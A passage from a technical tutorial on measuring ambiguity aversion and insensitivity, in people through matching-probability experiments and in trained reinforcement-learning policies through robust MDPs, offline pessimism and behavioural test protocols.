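So m_s = 0.28 and m_c = 0.48, which gives b = 0.24 and a = 0.4. If the agent had thought the three events equally likely, the averages would have been the same. The tester can also recover both parameters of the rule. The contamination share equals a, and

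α = (1 + b/a)/2 = (1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.8

The method extends to more than three events. In general, a is 1 minus the slope of the matching probabilities plotted against the share of the basic events that each bet covers. *Belief hedges* illustrates this with an imaginary player who must guess which of six effort levels a partner will choose. Her matching probabilities are 0.50 for the lowest level, 0.20 for each of the four middle levels and 0.30 for the highest. These and her answers for the opposite bets give b = 0.08 and a = 0.43.

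### An additivity test of maxmin

The tester can rule out plain maxmin for the agent in the parcel example without knowing the agent's ambiguity set. A maxmin agent's matching probability for an event is the lowest probability that any model in the set gives it. The model that gives "today or tomorrow" its lowest probability also gives probabilities to "today" and "tomorrow" separately, and each is at least as high as the matching probability for that day. The two add up to the model's probability for "today or tomorrow", so the matching probability for "today or tomorrow" must be at least the sum of the matching probabilities for "today" and "tomorrow".

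Here the pair has a matching probability of 0.56, while those of its members add up to 0.38 + 0.26 = 0.64. The other two pairs also fall short by 0.08. On average, m_c is 0.48, which is less than 2m_s = 0.56. The lists use steps of 5 percentage points, so each recorded matching probability can be off by at most 0.025, and rounding can explain a gap of at most 0.075. The gap of 0.08 is slightly larger, so it counts if the agent makes no errors.

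The condition m_c ≥ 2 × m_s is equivalent to b ≥ a, so a tester can compare the two indexes to see whether they rule out maxmin. They rule it out for the imaginary player with b = 0.08 and a = 0.43. Her matching probabilities for the six effort levels add up to 1.6, but the lowest probabilities of exclusive events can never add up to more than 1.

Passing the test doesn't prove that an agent uses maxmin, and failing it rules out only the standard version of the rule, in which the agent applies expected utility to lotteries with stated odds.

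### What rests on assuming contamination

*Belief hedges* shows that, for an alpha-maxmin agent with any ambiguity set,

b = (2α − 1) × average gap between an event's highest and lowest probability

Neither this formula nor the additivity test assumes contamination. The equation relating a to the contamination share does, so recovering α also depends on that assumption.

The next table shows this difference for three rules from the previous section, with the same parameters. Each of three events has a nominal probability of one third. The average gap between highest and lowest probability is 0.4 in every row.

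| Agent | m_s | m_c | b | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.8, contamination 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.4 |
| Maxmin, contamination 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.4 |
| Maxmin, total variation 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Maxmin, capped ratio 1.4 | 0.07 | 0.53 | 0.40 | −0.4 |
| α = 0.8, total variation 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0 |

The three maxmin agents are equally averse as measured by b, and their sets are equally wide. But the sets have different shapes, so a is 0.4 for contamination, 0 for total variation and −0.4 for the capped ratio. Contamination pulls the middle of each event's range towards one half, so single events and pairs look more alike. Total variation moves the lowest and highest probabilities by the same amount in opposite directions, which leaves the difference between single events and pairs unchanged. The capped ratio increases that difference. Someone who read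 a as perceived ambiguity would conclude that the total-variation agent perceives none.

In the last row, the formula for α fails because it divides by zero. No other bet on these three events would help, since this agent values every action that depends on them the same as a plain maxmin agent with a total-variation radius of 0.12. Both subtract 0.12 times the gap between the best and the worst utility from the expected utility. Adding events therefore doesn't always separate perception from attitude, which two-outcome bets confound. *Eliciting ambiguity with mixing bets* (2019) reaches the same conclusion for a different kind of question, in which the agent can bet on an event, bet against it or take a mixture of the two. An averse agent prefers the mixture at a range of odds, and this range widens with aversion, but its width can't be split into attitude and perception without further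 assumptions.

The indexes provide a partial check on the contamination assumption. Because α lies between 0 and 1, contamination requires b to lie between −a and a. If b is larger than a, contamination is wrong but maxmin may be right. Maxmin is wrong if b is smaller than a, so both can be true only when b equals a.

### Betting on the stock market under time pressure

The first version of the 2018 paper, by Baillon, Huang and colleagues (2016), includes an experiment with 104 students in Rotterdam. They could win €20 by betting on how the Amsterdam stock index would move during the roughly 25-minute session. In the first part, the possible outcomes were a fall of more than 0.2%, a rise of more than 0.2% or anything in between. One group had 25 seconds for each question in this part, and the other had no time limit. Both groups then answered a second set of questions without a time limit.

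The analysis excluded five students who missed a deadline, leaving 99. The average a was between 0.15 and 0.17 without time pressure and 0.34 with it. Time pressure had no detectable effect on b. Baillon and colleagues infer that hurry makes people worse at telling likelihoods apart without making them dislike ambiguity more. Individual scores were fairly stable between the two parts, with correlations of 0.70 to 0.89 across the indexes and groups, so the indexes seem to measure a persistent trait.

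The students weren't ambiguity averse to begin with. In the first part, the group without time pressure was slightly ambiguity seeking, with an average b of about −0.07 that was only marginally significant. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a responds to thinking time than that b would detect strong aversion.

Outside the laboratory, *Ambiguity attitudes in a large representative sample* finds that people with greater insensitivity (a higher *a*) were less likely to own shares or a private business. Aversion was only weakly related to owning shares.

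### Ambiguity premia under the smooth model

A matching probability measures caution as a probability, while *The strength of sensitivity to ambiguity* (Cubitt, van de Kuilen and Mukerji, 2018) measures it in money. The paper's ambiguity premium is what an ambiguity-neutral agent with the same beliefs and risk attitude would pay for a bet, minus what the actual agent would pay.

In an experiment in Tilburg, 88 students were shown a bag with 7 orange and 3 blue balls and another with 3 orange and 7 blue. A ball numbered 1 or 2 was drawn from a black bag to determine which of these two mixes would go into another bag. The students didn't know how many of the 12 balls in the black bag carried each number, but each was allowed a short private look inside, so they had some information, which differed from student to student. A winning bet on orange or blue paid €16, and the chance of winning was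 either 0.3 or 0.7.

Each student compared sure amounts with four bets, one on each known bag and one on each colour from the ambiguous bag. Her choices about the known bags reveal her utility function. If she values the ambiguous bet on orange more than the one on blue, the difference reveals which contents she expects. How far both values fall below what those beliefs justify reveals her attitude to ambiguity. Cubitt and colleagues estimated all three by fitting the smooth model to each student's 84 choices.

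The analysis excludes four students who switched back and forth within a list. For the other 84, the mean premium was 7.1% of the bet's expected value and the median was 7.0%. The median undervaluation due to risk aversion was 5.2%, so the two kinds of caution were about equally strong. A risk-neutral maxmin agent would value either colour at €4.80, 40% below the €8 implied by even beliefs. The mean premium among the students was less than a fifth of that discount.

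Assuming an even belief instead of estimating it would have changed the premium by at least 5 percentage points for 31 of the 84 students. Earlier experiments mostly compared a known urn with an unknown one and did not estimate beliefs. Their average premium was about 14%, and Cubitt and colleagues suggest that pessimistic beliefs may have inflated it.

The premium is easy to compare with a risk premium, but it depends on the smooth model being right and on a good estimate of utility. It is also imprecise for individuals, because a premium of 7% on an expected €8 is €0.56, which is less than the €0.80 steps between the sure amounts in the lists.

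### Partly specified lotteries

Another way to control what an agent perceives is to state the ambiguity. Burghart, Epper and Fehr (2014), in *A "Risky" Perspective on Uncertainty*, offered lotteries that give a minimum probability for each prize and leave the rest unassigned. For example, a lottery might have at least a 30% chance of winning and at least a 30% chance of losing, with 40% unassigned. If an alpha-maxmin agent accepts this description, its matching probability is

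0.3 + (1 − α) × 0.4

A match of 0.38 therefore implies α = 0.8, and the tester needs only this one bet.

Burghart and colleagues asked 203 participants questions that each offered one fully specified lottery and five partly specified ones. Across questions, they varied how much guaranteed winning probability a participant had to give up for each point of unassigned probability. Under alpha-maxmin, a point of unassigned probability is always worth 1 − α points of guaranteed winning probability. They tested whether each participant's choices were consistent with a constant rate before estimating it.

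The choices of 120 participants, or 59%, fitted the rule. Of these, 48% were ambiguity averse, 30% neutral and 22% ambiguity seeking, so the averse group was about 58 people, or 28% of everyone tested. For the other 41% of participants, aversion grew as the chance of a good outcome rose. Burghart and colleagues find this intuitive and give the example of a cancer patient who prefers a treatment with a known small benefit if he will probably recover, but chooses a treatment with unknown effects if he will almost certainly die. No single α describes such a person, and an average over all his choices would depend on which lotteries the tester included.

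The method estimates α accurately only if participants treat the whole stated range as possible. Otherwise, a participant who is fully pessimistic over a narrower range may appear mildly pessimistic over the stated one.

### Choices from budgets

*Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which 154 participants divided a budget among three securities. Each security paid one token in one of three states and nothing in the others. The second state had a known probability of one third, and the first and third shared the remaining two thirds in an unknown proportion. The securities' prices varied from question to question.

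A participant can escape the ambiguity by buying equal amounts of the first and third securities, since her payoff is then the same in both uncertain states. How much she will pay to do so reveals α. Suppose she considers every split of the two thirds possible. Starting from equal amounts, moving money from the third security to the first raises the payoff that gets the weight 1 − α and lowers the one that gets the weight α. For α of at least one half, the move isn't worthwhile as long as

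price of the first ≥ price of the third × (1 − α)/α

and the same holds with the two securities exchanged. With α = 0.55, she keeps the amounts equal until one price is about 22% higher than the other. With α = 0.8, one price has to be four times the other, and with α = 1 she never departs from equal amounts.

Dembo and colleagues test theories without assuming a particular utility function, by calculating how far they would have to shrink a participant's budgets before her choices no longer contradicted a given theory. A score of 0.9 means shrinking them to 90%, so the inconsistent choices waste up to a tenth of her money. Only 20 participants made choices perfectly consistent with maximising some utility function. Expected utility with equal probabilities for the three states scored above 0.9 for 28.6% of participants.

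They then compared alpha-maxmin with a theory that has no ambiguity aversion, in which people give each state a probability of one third but needn't maximise expected utility. Alpha-maxmin fitted better for 42.9% of participants, and the other theory fitted better for 44.8%. Using the better of the two for each person raised the share with scores above 0.9 from 28.6% to 50.0%. Almost half of the participants therefore depart from expected utility in a way that an analyst who fitted only ambiguity models could easily mistake for ambiguity aversion.

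The best-fitting α was usually just above one half. Dembo and colleagues interpret this as mild aversion, but the data are also consistent with other interpretations. A participant with α = 0.55 who considers every split possible makes the same choices as a plain maxmin participant who considers only probabilities between about 0.30 and 0.37 for each uncertain state.

Dembo and colleagues did not fit the smooth model in the same way, because its ambiguity parameter and the scale of its utility function enter only as a product. Cubitt and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing the form of the utility function in advance. They therefore have estimates for every student, but they can't determine from the fit whether some students follow a different rule altogether. The budget test can detect such students, but it requires many more questions.

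### When monotonicity fails

An agent that picks at random from lists running from 0 to 100% has a matching probability of about 0.5 for every event. Its b is therefore about 0, which looks neutral, but its a is about 1. An a above 1 violates monotonicity, because it means that single events have higher matching probabilities on average than pairs of events. Analysts should therefore check the individual lists before interpreting a high a as an attitude.

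Excluding erratic participants can bias the sample, but including them adds noise. Baillon and colleagues kept them in the stock-market experiment and repeated the analysis without them. Without them, time pressure still affected a, but a small change in b between the two parts of the experiment disappeared. Reporting both analyses is a sensible precaution, especially since violations were most common under time pressure, the condition of interest.

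A different failure of monotonicity casts doubt on the interpretation of b. Most models of ambiguity aversion assume that an agent never chooses an option if another is better in every state. *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion* (2022) describes an experiment in which the Ellsberg-type choice breaks this rule, so these models can't explain it. Participants made the choice just as often as in an ordinary Ellsberg experiment. So b may partly measure a preference for options with stated odds, even where the unknown odds give no reason for caution. A tester can check for this by including a few questions in which the option with stated odds is worse in every state.

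### Distrust of the experimenter

An agent that suspects the experimenter of rigging the bets gives low matching probabilities to both an event and its complement. If an otherwise neutral agent expects the experimenter to cut its chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.35 whichever side it bets on, its two matching probabilities add up to 0.70 and b is 0.30. This suspicion can't be distinguished from ambiguity aversion using the answers alone, so the experiment's design has to address it.

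Li, Fairley and Fenneman (2024) surveyed 69 studies in *Does it matter how we produce ambiguity in experiments?* and found several such remedies. Many experimenters let participants choose the winning colour, although participants may still worry that the experimenter knows which colour is popular. Some had an outsider fill the urn, in one case a researcher's four-year-old son. Others used natural events that no experimenter controls, such as temperatures or stock indices. Cubitt and colleagues gave bets on each colour the same chance of counting for payment, so rigging the bag would not have saved them money.

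Li and colleagues then compared four ways of producing ambiguity with 233 students: the experimenter filled the urn, another participant filled it, or its contents came from a lottery with stated odds or from random numbers from nature. Neither aversion nor insensitivity differed significantly between these methods. This is some evidence that distrust isn't the main source of measured aversion, but with about 58 students per method the experiment could have missed a modest effect. With the lottery, students' choice lists were notably less consistent with their direct choices between the same urns. Li and colleagues recommend the simplest method, in which the experimenter fills the urn and the participant picks the colour.

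### Mistaking insensitivity for aversion

The most consequential error for a study of conservatism is to test only events of similar likelihood. When matching probabilities are a straight-line function of the agent's best-guess probability P, as they are under contamination, the two indexes predict how far an agent undervalues an event:

P − matching probability = b/2 + a × (P − 0.5)

Suppose an agent has a = 0.4 and b = 0, making it insensitive but not averse. Its matching probability is 0.74 for an event with P = 0.9 and 0.26 for one with P = 0.1. The agent would seem conservative to a tester who offered only likely successes, and reckless to one who offered only unlikely ones. The two deviations cancel when the tester includes each event's opposite.

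The agent in the parcel example has the same a, and its b is 0.24. It undervalues an event with P = 0.9 by 0.28 and one with P = 0.5 by 0.12. Its matching probability for "later", which has P = 0.2, is also 0.2, and it overvalues less likely events. People often show the same pattern. According to *Belief hedges*, experiments find strong ambiguity aversion for likely events, weaker aversion for moderately likely ones and ambiguity seeking for unlikely ones.

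Insensitivity also has practical effects that aversion doesn't. If a precaution raises the probability of success from 0.5 to 0.6, the matching probability of an agent with a = 0.4 rises by only 0.06. The agent will therefore pay too little for the precaution, even though a low matching probability for success might have made it seem too cautious.

The indexes also depend on which events the tester chooses. *Belief hedges* describes an urn with 90 numbered balls, of which the first 30 are red and the rest are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. If the three events are red, non-red with an odd number, and non-red with an even number, the agent knows that each has a probability of one third, so both indexes are zero. If the events are red, black and yellow, the same agent may be averse to ambiguity. An index therefore describes an agent's attitude to a particular source of uncertainty,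 and a tester should use events from the source that matters in the application.

Rare events need separate measurement. *Belief hedges* recommends events with probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95, because behaviour becomes irregular outside that range. *Zooming in on ambiguity attitudes* (Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu, 2018) reports an Ellsberg-like experiment with very unlikely events. People overweighted these events, more so when an event stood alone than when it formed part of a larger one. The straight-line formula gives the same pattern when a is larger than b, but Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu advise caution in extending results from moderately likely events to rare ones.

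## Testing policies trained to be robust or pessimistic

Training gives a walking robot or a stock-control program a policy, a rule that picks an action in each situation. Neither can answer a list of questions about bets, so a tester has to work out how conservative the policy is from the actions it picks. The developer's training settings are a poor substitute for such a test.

### Robust Markov decision processes

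An ordinary Markov decision process has one set of transition probabilities. A robust one has an ambiguity set C of them, and the designer looks for the policy π with the best worst-case return:

choose π to maximise min E(discounted total payoff, under π and P), over all P in C

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, scales down each payoff once for every step of delay. Under rectangularity, which lets the worst case differ freely from one state and action to the next, the best policy satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

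Q(s, a) = payoff(s, a) + γ × min E(V(s′), under P), over all P in C(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, and V(s′) is the highest Q available in the next state s′. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard way to solve the equation. A program starts with all values at zero, computes the right-hand side for every state and action, and then repeats the computation with the new values. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

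C(s, a) usually contains every set of transition probabilities within some radius of the nominal one. The effect of this radius depends on the task as well as on the distance measure, so the radius alone does not measure how conservative the policy is. Suppose an agent earns 1 at every step until it fails, and the nominal chance of failure is 1% per step. A total-variation radius of 0.01 raises that chance to 2% in the worst case. With γ = 0.9, this lowers the value of the task from 9.2 to 8.5, or by 8%. With γ = 0.99, it lowers the value from 50.3 to 33.6, or by 33%, because the extra danger recurs over many more steps that still matter. Chen and colleagues find more generally that, under total variation, the radius starts to shrink the differences in value between states considerably once it is about as large as 1 − γ.

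Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal (2025) point out in *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* that the radius has no intuitive link to the features of a task, and that a large radius can slow or destabilise learning. A policy trained with a large radius may therefore get a low return because it learned badly, and a tester who looks only at the return could mistake this for caution.

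### What rectangularity adds

Rectangularity makes the Bellman equation work, but it can also create caution that the designer never intended.

Consider a task with two steps, each of which pays 50 if it succeeds. A single unknown number p, between 0.3 and 0.7, determines both chances of success, which are p at step one and 1 − p at step two. For example, a delivery robot might have to cross a bridge in one direction and then the other, with a wind that helps it one way and hinders it on the way back. The expected total is

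50 × p + 50 × (1 − p) = 50

whatever p is. Ambiguity about p therefore makes no difference to a risk-neutral agent that plans for the worst single value of p. A rectangular planner assumes the worst at each step separately, so it uses p = 0.3 for the first step and p = 0.7 for the second. This gives it a 30% chance of success both times and a total of 30. If it could have a sure 40 instead, it would take it, although the task is worth 50 under every model the designer considers possible.

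Rectangularity doesn't always have this effect. If the chance of success were p at both steps, the worst case would be p = 0.3, and both planners would value the task at 30. The range for p is the same in the two tasks, but in the first one the rectangular planner's entire drop of 20 comes from combining values of p that can't occur together. A tester who knows the ambiguity set can measure how much of a drop comes from rectangularity by calculating the worst case with and without it.

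There are two common versions of the assumption, which Ou and Bi explain as a game against nature. In the state-action version, nature picks the worst probabilities after seeing the agent's action. In the state version, nature has to pick them before seeing the action, which generally leads to less conservative policies. Suppose an agent can take a bet that pays 100 on success, a bet that pays 100 on failure, or a sure 40, and the probability of success is again between 0.3 and 0.7. Under the state-action version, each bet is worth 30, so the agent takes the 40. Under the state version, the agent can guarantee an expected 50 by tossing a coin to choose between the bets, as in Raiffa's argument about the two urns. Two policies trained with the same radius can therefore make different choices if they use different versions of the assumption.

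Ou and Bi prove that the general problem without rectangularity is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that the best policy may also depend on earlier steps, not only on the current state. In the task with the same p at both steps, for instance, a failure at step one is a reason to expect failure at step two. Wang and colleagues propose a policy that learns about a fixed but unknown environment in this way, and prove that its performance approaches the best possible as the effective length of the task grows. They also warn that an overly powerful adversary makes an agent prepare for unrealistic worst cases, as the bridge planner does when it assumes a headwind in both directions.

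### Pessimistic estimates and cautious choices

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience and can't try new actions until it is deployed. Many methods deliberately lower the agent's value estimates, so a natural test is to compare the return it predicts with the return it gets. This measures how pessimistic the estimates are, not how cautious the agent's choices are.

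Subtracting 10 from the value of every action changes no decision, because the best action is still the best. The same is true of payoffs. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, notes that adding a constant to all of them leaves the optimal policies unchanged. With γ = 0.99, for example, taking 0.1 off the payoff at every step of an endless task lowers every value by 10. (If the agent can end the task early, the deduction does matter, because it makes stopping more attractive.)

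A penalty affects choices only if it differs between actions:

| | Estimated value | After subtracting 10 | After a penalty for scarce data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar action | 50 | 40 | 48 |
| Rarely tried action | 60 | 50 | 45 |

The agent in the last column subtracts less on average than the agent in the middle column (8.5 compared with 10). But it is the only one that switches to the familiar action, giving up 10 in estimated value.

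The gap between predicted and realised return is also misleading because even a neutral agent has one. Ou and Bi describe the optimizer's curse, in which anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed because that estimate is probably too high. Suppose ten actions are all worth 50, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10. The highest estimate will be about 65 on average, so a neutral agent will predict about 15 too much. An agent that subtracts 15 from every estimate will always choose the same action as the neutral agent, but it will predict about 50 and be right on average. Judged by the gap, the neutral agent looks reckless and the other looks accurate, even though they behave identically.

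### From conservative Q-learning to Bayesian agents

The early methods were designed to prevent overestimation, and *A Tutorial* (2025) describes two of them. Clipped double Q-learning trains two estimates and uses the lower one to counteract the bias from always picking the highest estimate. Conservative Q-learning, from 2020, adds a term to the training objective that keeps value estimates low. A theoretical counterpart, pessimistic value iteration, subtracts a separate penalty for each state and action. According to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the penalty is small where data are plentiful, so the policy avoids actions with little data, even if they might be very good.

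This kind of pessimism has a statistical justification. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that without pessimism, the usual guarantees require data that cover every policy the agent might consider, whereas a pessimistic agent can do about as well as any single policy that the data cover well. A developer can therefore use the penalty to compensate for unreliable estimates without particularly wanting a cautious agent.

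Whether pessimism is necessary is less clear. *UNIQ* (2026) cites work from 2021 as proof that the amount of data needed without pessimism can grow exponentially with the length of the task. But *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) reports that greedy, optimistic and pessimistic rules all have the best possible worst-case guarantee for bandits, problems with no changing state. Each rule can beat the others in particular cases, and pessimism does better when the data often include good actions. Both claims can be true because they concern different problems, but the second makes me doubt that pessimism is needed in general.

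*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) provides practical evidence that explicit conservatism is not generally needed. Its algorithm, NEUBAY, trains several models of the environment and maximises the average return over them, which makes it ambiguity-neutral by design. On 33 benchmark datasets, it was competitive overall with the leading conservative methods, and it set new records on seven. It did best where the recorded behaviour was poor, and on medium-quality data with moderate coverage. NEUBAY measures how much its models disagree, but uses this only to decide when to stop a simulated sequence of actions. A developer therefore can't infer that a policy is conservative just because its training code estimates uncertainty.

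Ni and colleagues also ran a small experiment that tests choices directly. An agent has 100 pulls on a two-armed machine. The data contain only pulls of the first arm, which pays 1 with probability 0.5 and otherwise nothing. The agent's models disagree roughly ten times as much about the second arm as about the first. If the penalty for disagreement is large enough, the agent pulls the first arm every time, however good the second is. With no penalty, it tries the second arm briefly and then settles on the better arm.

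In an invented example, the unpenalised agent spends 10 pulls on a second arm that gives a reward with probability 0.2, then returns to the first. It averages 0.47 per pull, compared with 0.5 for the penalised agent. If the second arm gives a reward with probability 0.8, the unpenalised agent averages 0.8 and the penalised agent still gets 0.5. Plotting return against the quality of the unseen arm therefore shows whether an agent avoids what it doesn't know, and how much return it loses by doing so. The plot doesn't show why the agent avoids the arm, because an agent that believed the second arm to be bad would produce the same flat line as the penalised agent.

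### A test protocol

The earlier test that changes only what an agent knows can be adapted to trained policies, with return as a separate measurement:

1. Build two versions of a task with the same payoffs, the same layout and the same true chance of success, say 0.5. In one version, let the agent observe 100 earlier attempts, half of them successful. In the other, let it observe only two, one of them successful. The versions then differ only in what the agent can learn about the dynamics.
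2. Offer an alternative route with a displayed chance of the same prize, and vary that chance until the agent switches. The switching point is the agent's matching probability. First check that the policy understands the display by letting it choose between two displayed chances.
3. Swap the payoffs for success and failure and repeat, to detect an agent that is merely pessimistic about success.
4. Train each kind of policy several times from different random seeds. Include a control policy that uses the same network and training time but only the nominal model.
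5. Change the dynamics by increasing amounts, without retraining, and plot each policy's return against the size of the change.

Evaluators should report the results for each seed separately. If five training runs give matching probabilities of 0.28, 0.30, 0.32, 0.45 and 0.50, the training method has produced three cautious policies and two nearly neutral ones, and the average of 0.37 is not typical of either group. A developer who deploys one of these policies needs to know which kind it is.

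Satheesh and colleagues plot curves like those in step 5 for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They add noise to its actions, its observations or the environment, and measure the return at each noise level. Policies trained with a small radius cope badly with these disturbances, while those trained with a large one are so cautious that they perform poorly. Their method increases the radius during training at a pace that depends on how well the agent is coping. Averaged over several environments and disturbances, its return was 24.1% higher than that of the alternatives, which included policies with a fixed radius. This suggests that a policy's behaviour depends on both the final radius and how training reached it.

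### Why the curves don't identify the rule

Suppose an agent chooses between a safe route that pays 40 and an uncertain one that pays 100 with probability p. A policy that takes the uncertain route has an expected return of 30, 50 or 70 when p is 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. A policy that takes the safe route gets 40 each time. The two curves cross at p = 0.4, so the safe policy gives up 10 under the nominal model and gains 10 if p turns out to be 0.3. This is useful to know, but at least four different agents have the flat curve:

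| Agent | Route when p is unknown | Route when it knows that p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral maxmin, range 0.3 to 0.7 | Safe | Uncertain |
| Risk-neutral, believes p is 0.35 | Safe | Uncertain |
| CVaR with t = 71.4% | Safe | Safe |
| Never learned to complete the uncertain route | Safe | Safe |

The matched environments separate the first two agents from the last two. Swapping the payoffs then distinguishes the maxmin agent from the pessimist. The tester can identify the agent that never learned the route by starting it partway along and checking whether it reaches the end.

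Good performance under shift can also come from learning during the test. An agent with a memory may detect that the floor has become slippery and change its gait, without having planned for the worst. Clearing its memory at regular intervals shows how much of its performance depends on such learning. A curve also covers only the kind of change that the tester thought of. A robot that copes well with noisy motors may still fall over when it carries a heavier load.

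### Agents trained to seek or avoid the unknown

In *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) trained agents to be sensitive to risk or ambiguity and tested them on urns. They used meta-training, in which an agent with memory practises on many related tasks so that it learns to adapt to new ones. Standard meta-training produces an agent that is neutral to both risk and ambiguity.

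A parameter β in the training environment changes the agent's attitude to risk. After the agent acts, the environment draws several possible next states and, depending on β, favours those the agent values highly or those it values little. For small β, the agent's valuation is approximately the mean plus β times the variance, so a negative β makes it risk-averse. The agent with β = 0 should have been risk-neutral but wasn't quite, which is a good reason to include a control policy in any such test.

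For ambiguity, Grau-Moya and colleagues used an ensemble of 20 agents as the ambiguity set. The agents learned to choose between urns of ten marbles, in which a white marble gives a reward of 0, a green one 1 and a red one −1. Their value estimates are similar for familiar urns, because they all learned the same solution, but tend to differ for urns with new colours. A second policy makes the final choice using only the mean and standard deviation of the ensemble's values for each urn, so it can detect that an urn is unfamiliar but can't easily infer what is in it. This policy also trained on urns with blue marbles, which weren't in the ensemble's training. Depending on the version, a blue marble gave a reward of −1, 0, 1 or 2.

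The test used yellow marbles, which were new to both the ensemble and the second policy. The agent chose between an urn of white marbles, worth a sure 0, and an urn with a mixture of green, red and yellow marbles. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained five agents for each condition and tested each on all 66 possible mixtures, with 100 orderings of the marbles per mixture. As the number of yellow marbles rose, the ensemble disagreed more, agents that had lost from blue marbles chose the mixed urn less often, and agents that had gained from blue marbles chose it more often.

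The pattern was similar when the agents couldn't see the contents and had to learn about the urns over 20 draws. But every agent, including those trained to like novelty, drew first from the urn with marbles of a single colour. One draw reveals everything about that urn, so it makes sense to try it first. A tester who looked only at the first choice would have classified all the agents as averse.

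In a final experiment, agents moved around a small grid world for 80 steps and could pick up 20 marbles, some of them grey, a new colour. Across 200 starting layouts, agents with good experiences of novelty picked up more grey marbles than agents with bad experiences of it. The agents with bad experiences also collected slightly fewer green marbles, because reaching them all is harder when avoiding both red and grey.

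The experiments show convincingly that training can control how an agent reacts to the unfamiliar. I'm less sure that they show ambiguity aversion. An agent that lost 1 on every blue marble can reasonably expect to lose 1 on the next unknown colour too, so it would avoid yellow marbles even if it only maximised its expected payoff. Take an urn with 4 green, 2 red and 4 yellow marbles. A maxmin agent that thinks a yellow marble could pay anything from −1 to 1 values a draw at −0.2, and so does a neutral agent that is sure yellow marbles pay −1. Reversing the sign of the yellow payoff would distinguish them, because the neutral agent would then value the draw at 0.6 and the maxmin agent would still value it at −0.2. None of the experiments included such a reversal.

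The second policy also learns its own response to disagreement within the ensemble and doesn't have to take the minimum over it, so the results aren't evidence of a maxmin rule. In later work, Ni and colleagues average over their ensemble, while *UNIQ* uses the disagreement to set how pessimistic to be in each state. A tester therefore needs to know how a policy uses its ensemble before treating the ensemble as an ambiguity set.

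### When an agent would rather not know

Timing matters for maxmin agents even when they can't learn anything about the odds. Suppose the probability of success is between 0.3 and 0.7, and a fair coin decides whether the agent wins 100 for success or for failure. The agent can take this bet or a sure 40.

A risk-neutral maxmin agent that has to decide before the toss values the bet at 50 and takes it, because the coin removes the ambiguity, as in Raiffa's argument. If the agent sees the coin first, the worst case is a 30% chance whether the coin landed on success or failure, so it values the bet at 30 and takes the 40. An agent that foresees this values the situation at 40 if it will see the coin and at 50 if it won't, so it would pay up to 10 not to look, even though neither result is bad news.

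The cause is that the agent updates each model in its set separately and then takes the worst case over the updated set. Cheng (2020), in *Ambiguous Persuasion under Dynamic Consistency*, identifies this as a source of dynamic inconsistency, in which the agent no longer prefers to carry out a plan it made earlier. *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (2021) adds that maxmin agents can't avoid this inconsistency without restrictions on the information they receive and on their set of models, such as rectangularity.

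The agent can avoid this inconsistency in two well-known ways. It can choose its whole strategy before any information arrives and stick to it, as in the analysis of maxmin agents in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024). Information can't hurt such an agent, because the agent can always plan to ignore it. Alternatively, the agent can enlarge its set of models until the set is rectangular. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) shows that this restores consistency but can increase the ambiguity the agent perceives. In the example, the enlarged set includes a model in which the probability of success is 0.3 if the coin lands on success and 0.7 if it lands on failure. The bet is then worth only 30 even before the toss.

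| Maxmin agent | Value of the bet before the toss | Choice after seeing the coin | Would pay not to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates each model separately | 50 | Sure 40 | Up to 10 |
| Commits to a strategy in advance | 50 | Bet | Nothing |
| Uses the rectangular set | 30 | Sure 40 | Nothing |

All three agents start with the same range for the probability of success. A tester who measured them before the toss would find the first two neutral and the third conservative by 20. After the toss, the first and third would look equally conservative, and the second would still look neutral.

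A trained policy could be any of these kinds of agent. One that solves the robust Bellman equation behaves like the third agent, whereas one that updates an ensemble during the episode and then takes the worst case behaves like the first. To tell them apart, the tester can ask for a decision both before and after the toss, and let the agent choose whether to see the coin. Looking must carry no penalty and take no extra time, since otherwise an agent might skip it to save a step.

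## Recovering worst-case weights from a policy's actions

A tester may know what a policy does but not what it is trying to achieve. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from actions to an objective. Most of its methods assume that the agent maximises an expected payoff, so they can only explain caution by adjusting the payoffs. Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, adjust the probabilities as well. Their agent values an action at its lowest expected payoff over a set of models P, which they call the risk envelope and try to infer. For gains, the valuation is

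V(a) = min E(payoff of a, under q), over all q in P

The agent is neutral if P contains only the nominal model, and considers only the worst outcome if P contains every possible distribution. This is the maxmin rule with payoffs in place of utilities, but here an observer infers P from the agent's actions. Coherent risk measures have the same formula, so aversion to known risks can also make the inferred set larger.

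### What each choice rules out

Suppose an agent refuses a sure 35 and takes the ambiguous action, which pays 100 on success and 0 on failure. If the agent is risk-neutral, it values the action at 35 or more, so every model in its envelope assigns success a probability of at least 0.35. The observer can delete any model that assigns a lower probability.

The agent then accepts a sure 45. This shows that the envelope includes at least one model with a success probability of 0.45 or less, though it doesn't rule out any particular model. The worst-case success probability is therefore between 0.35 and 0.45.

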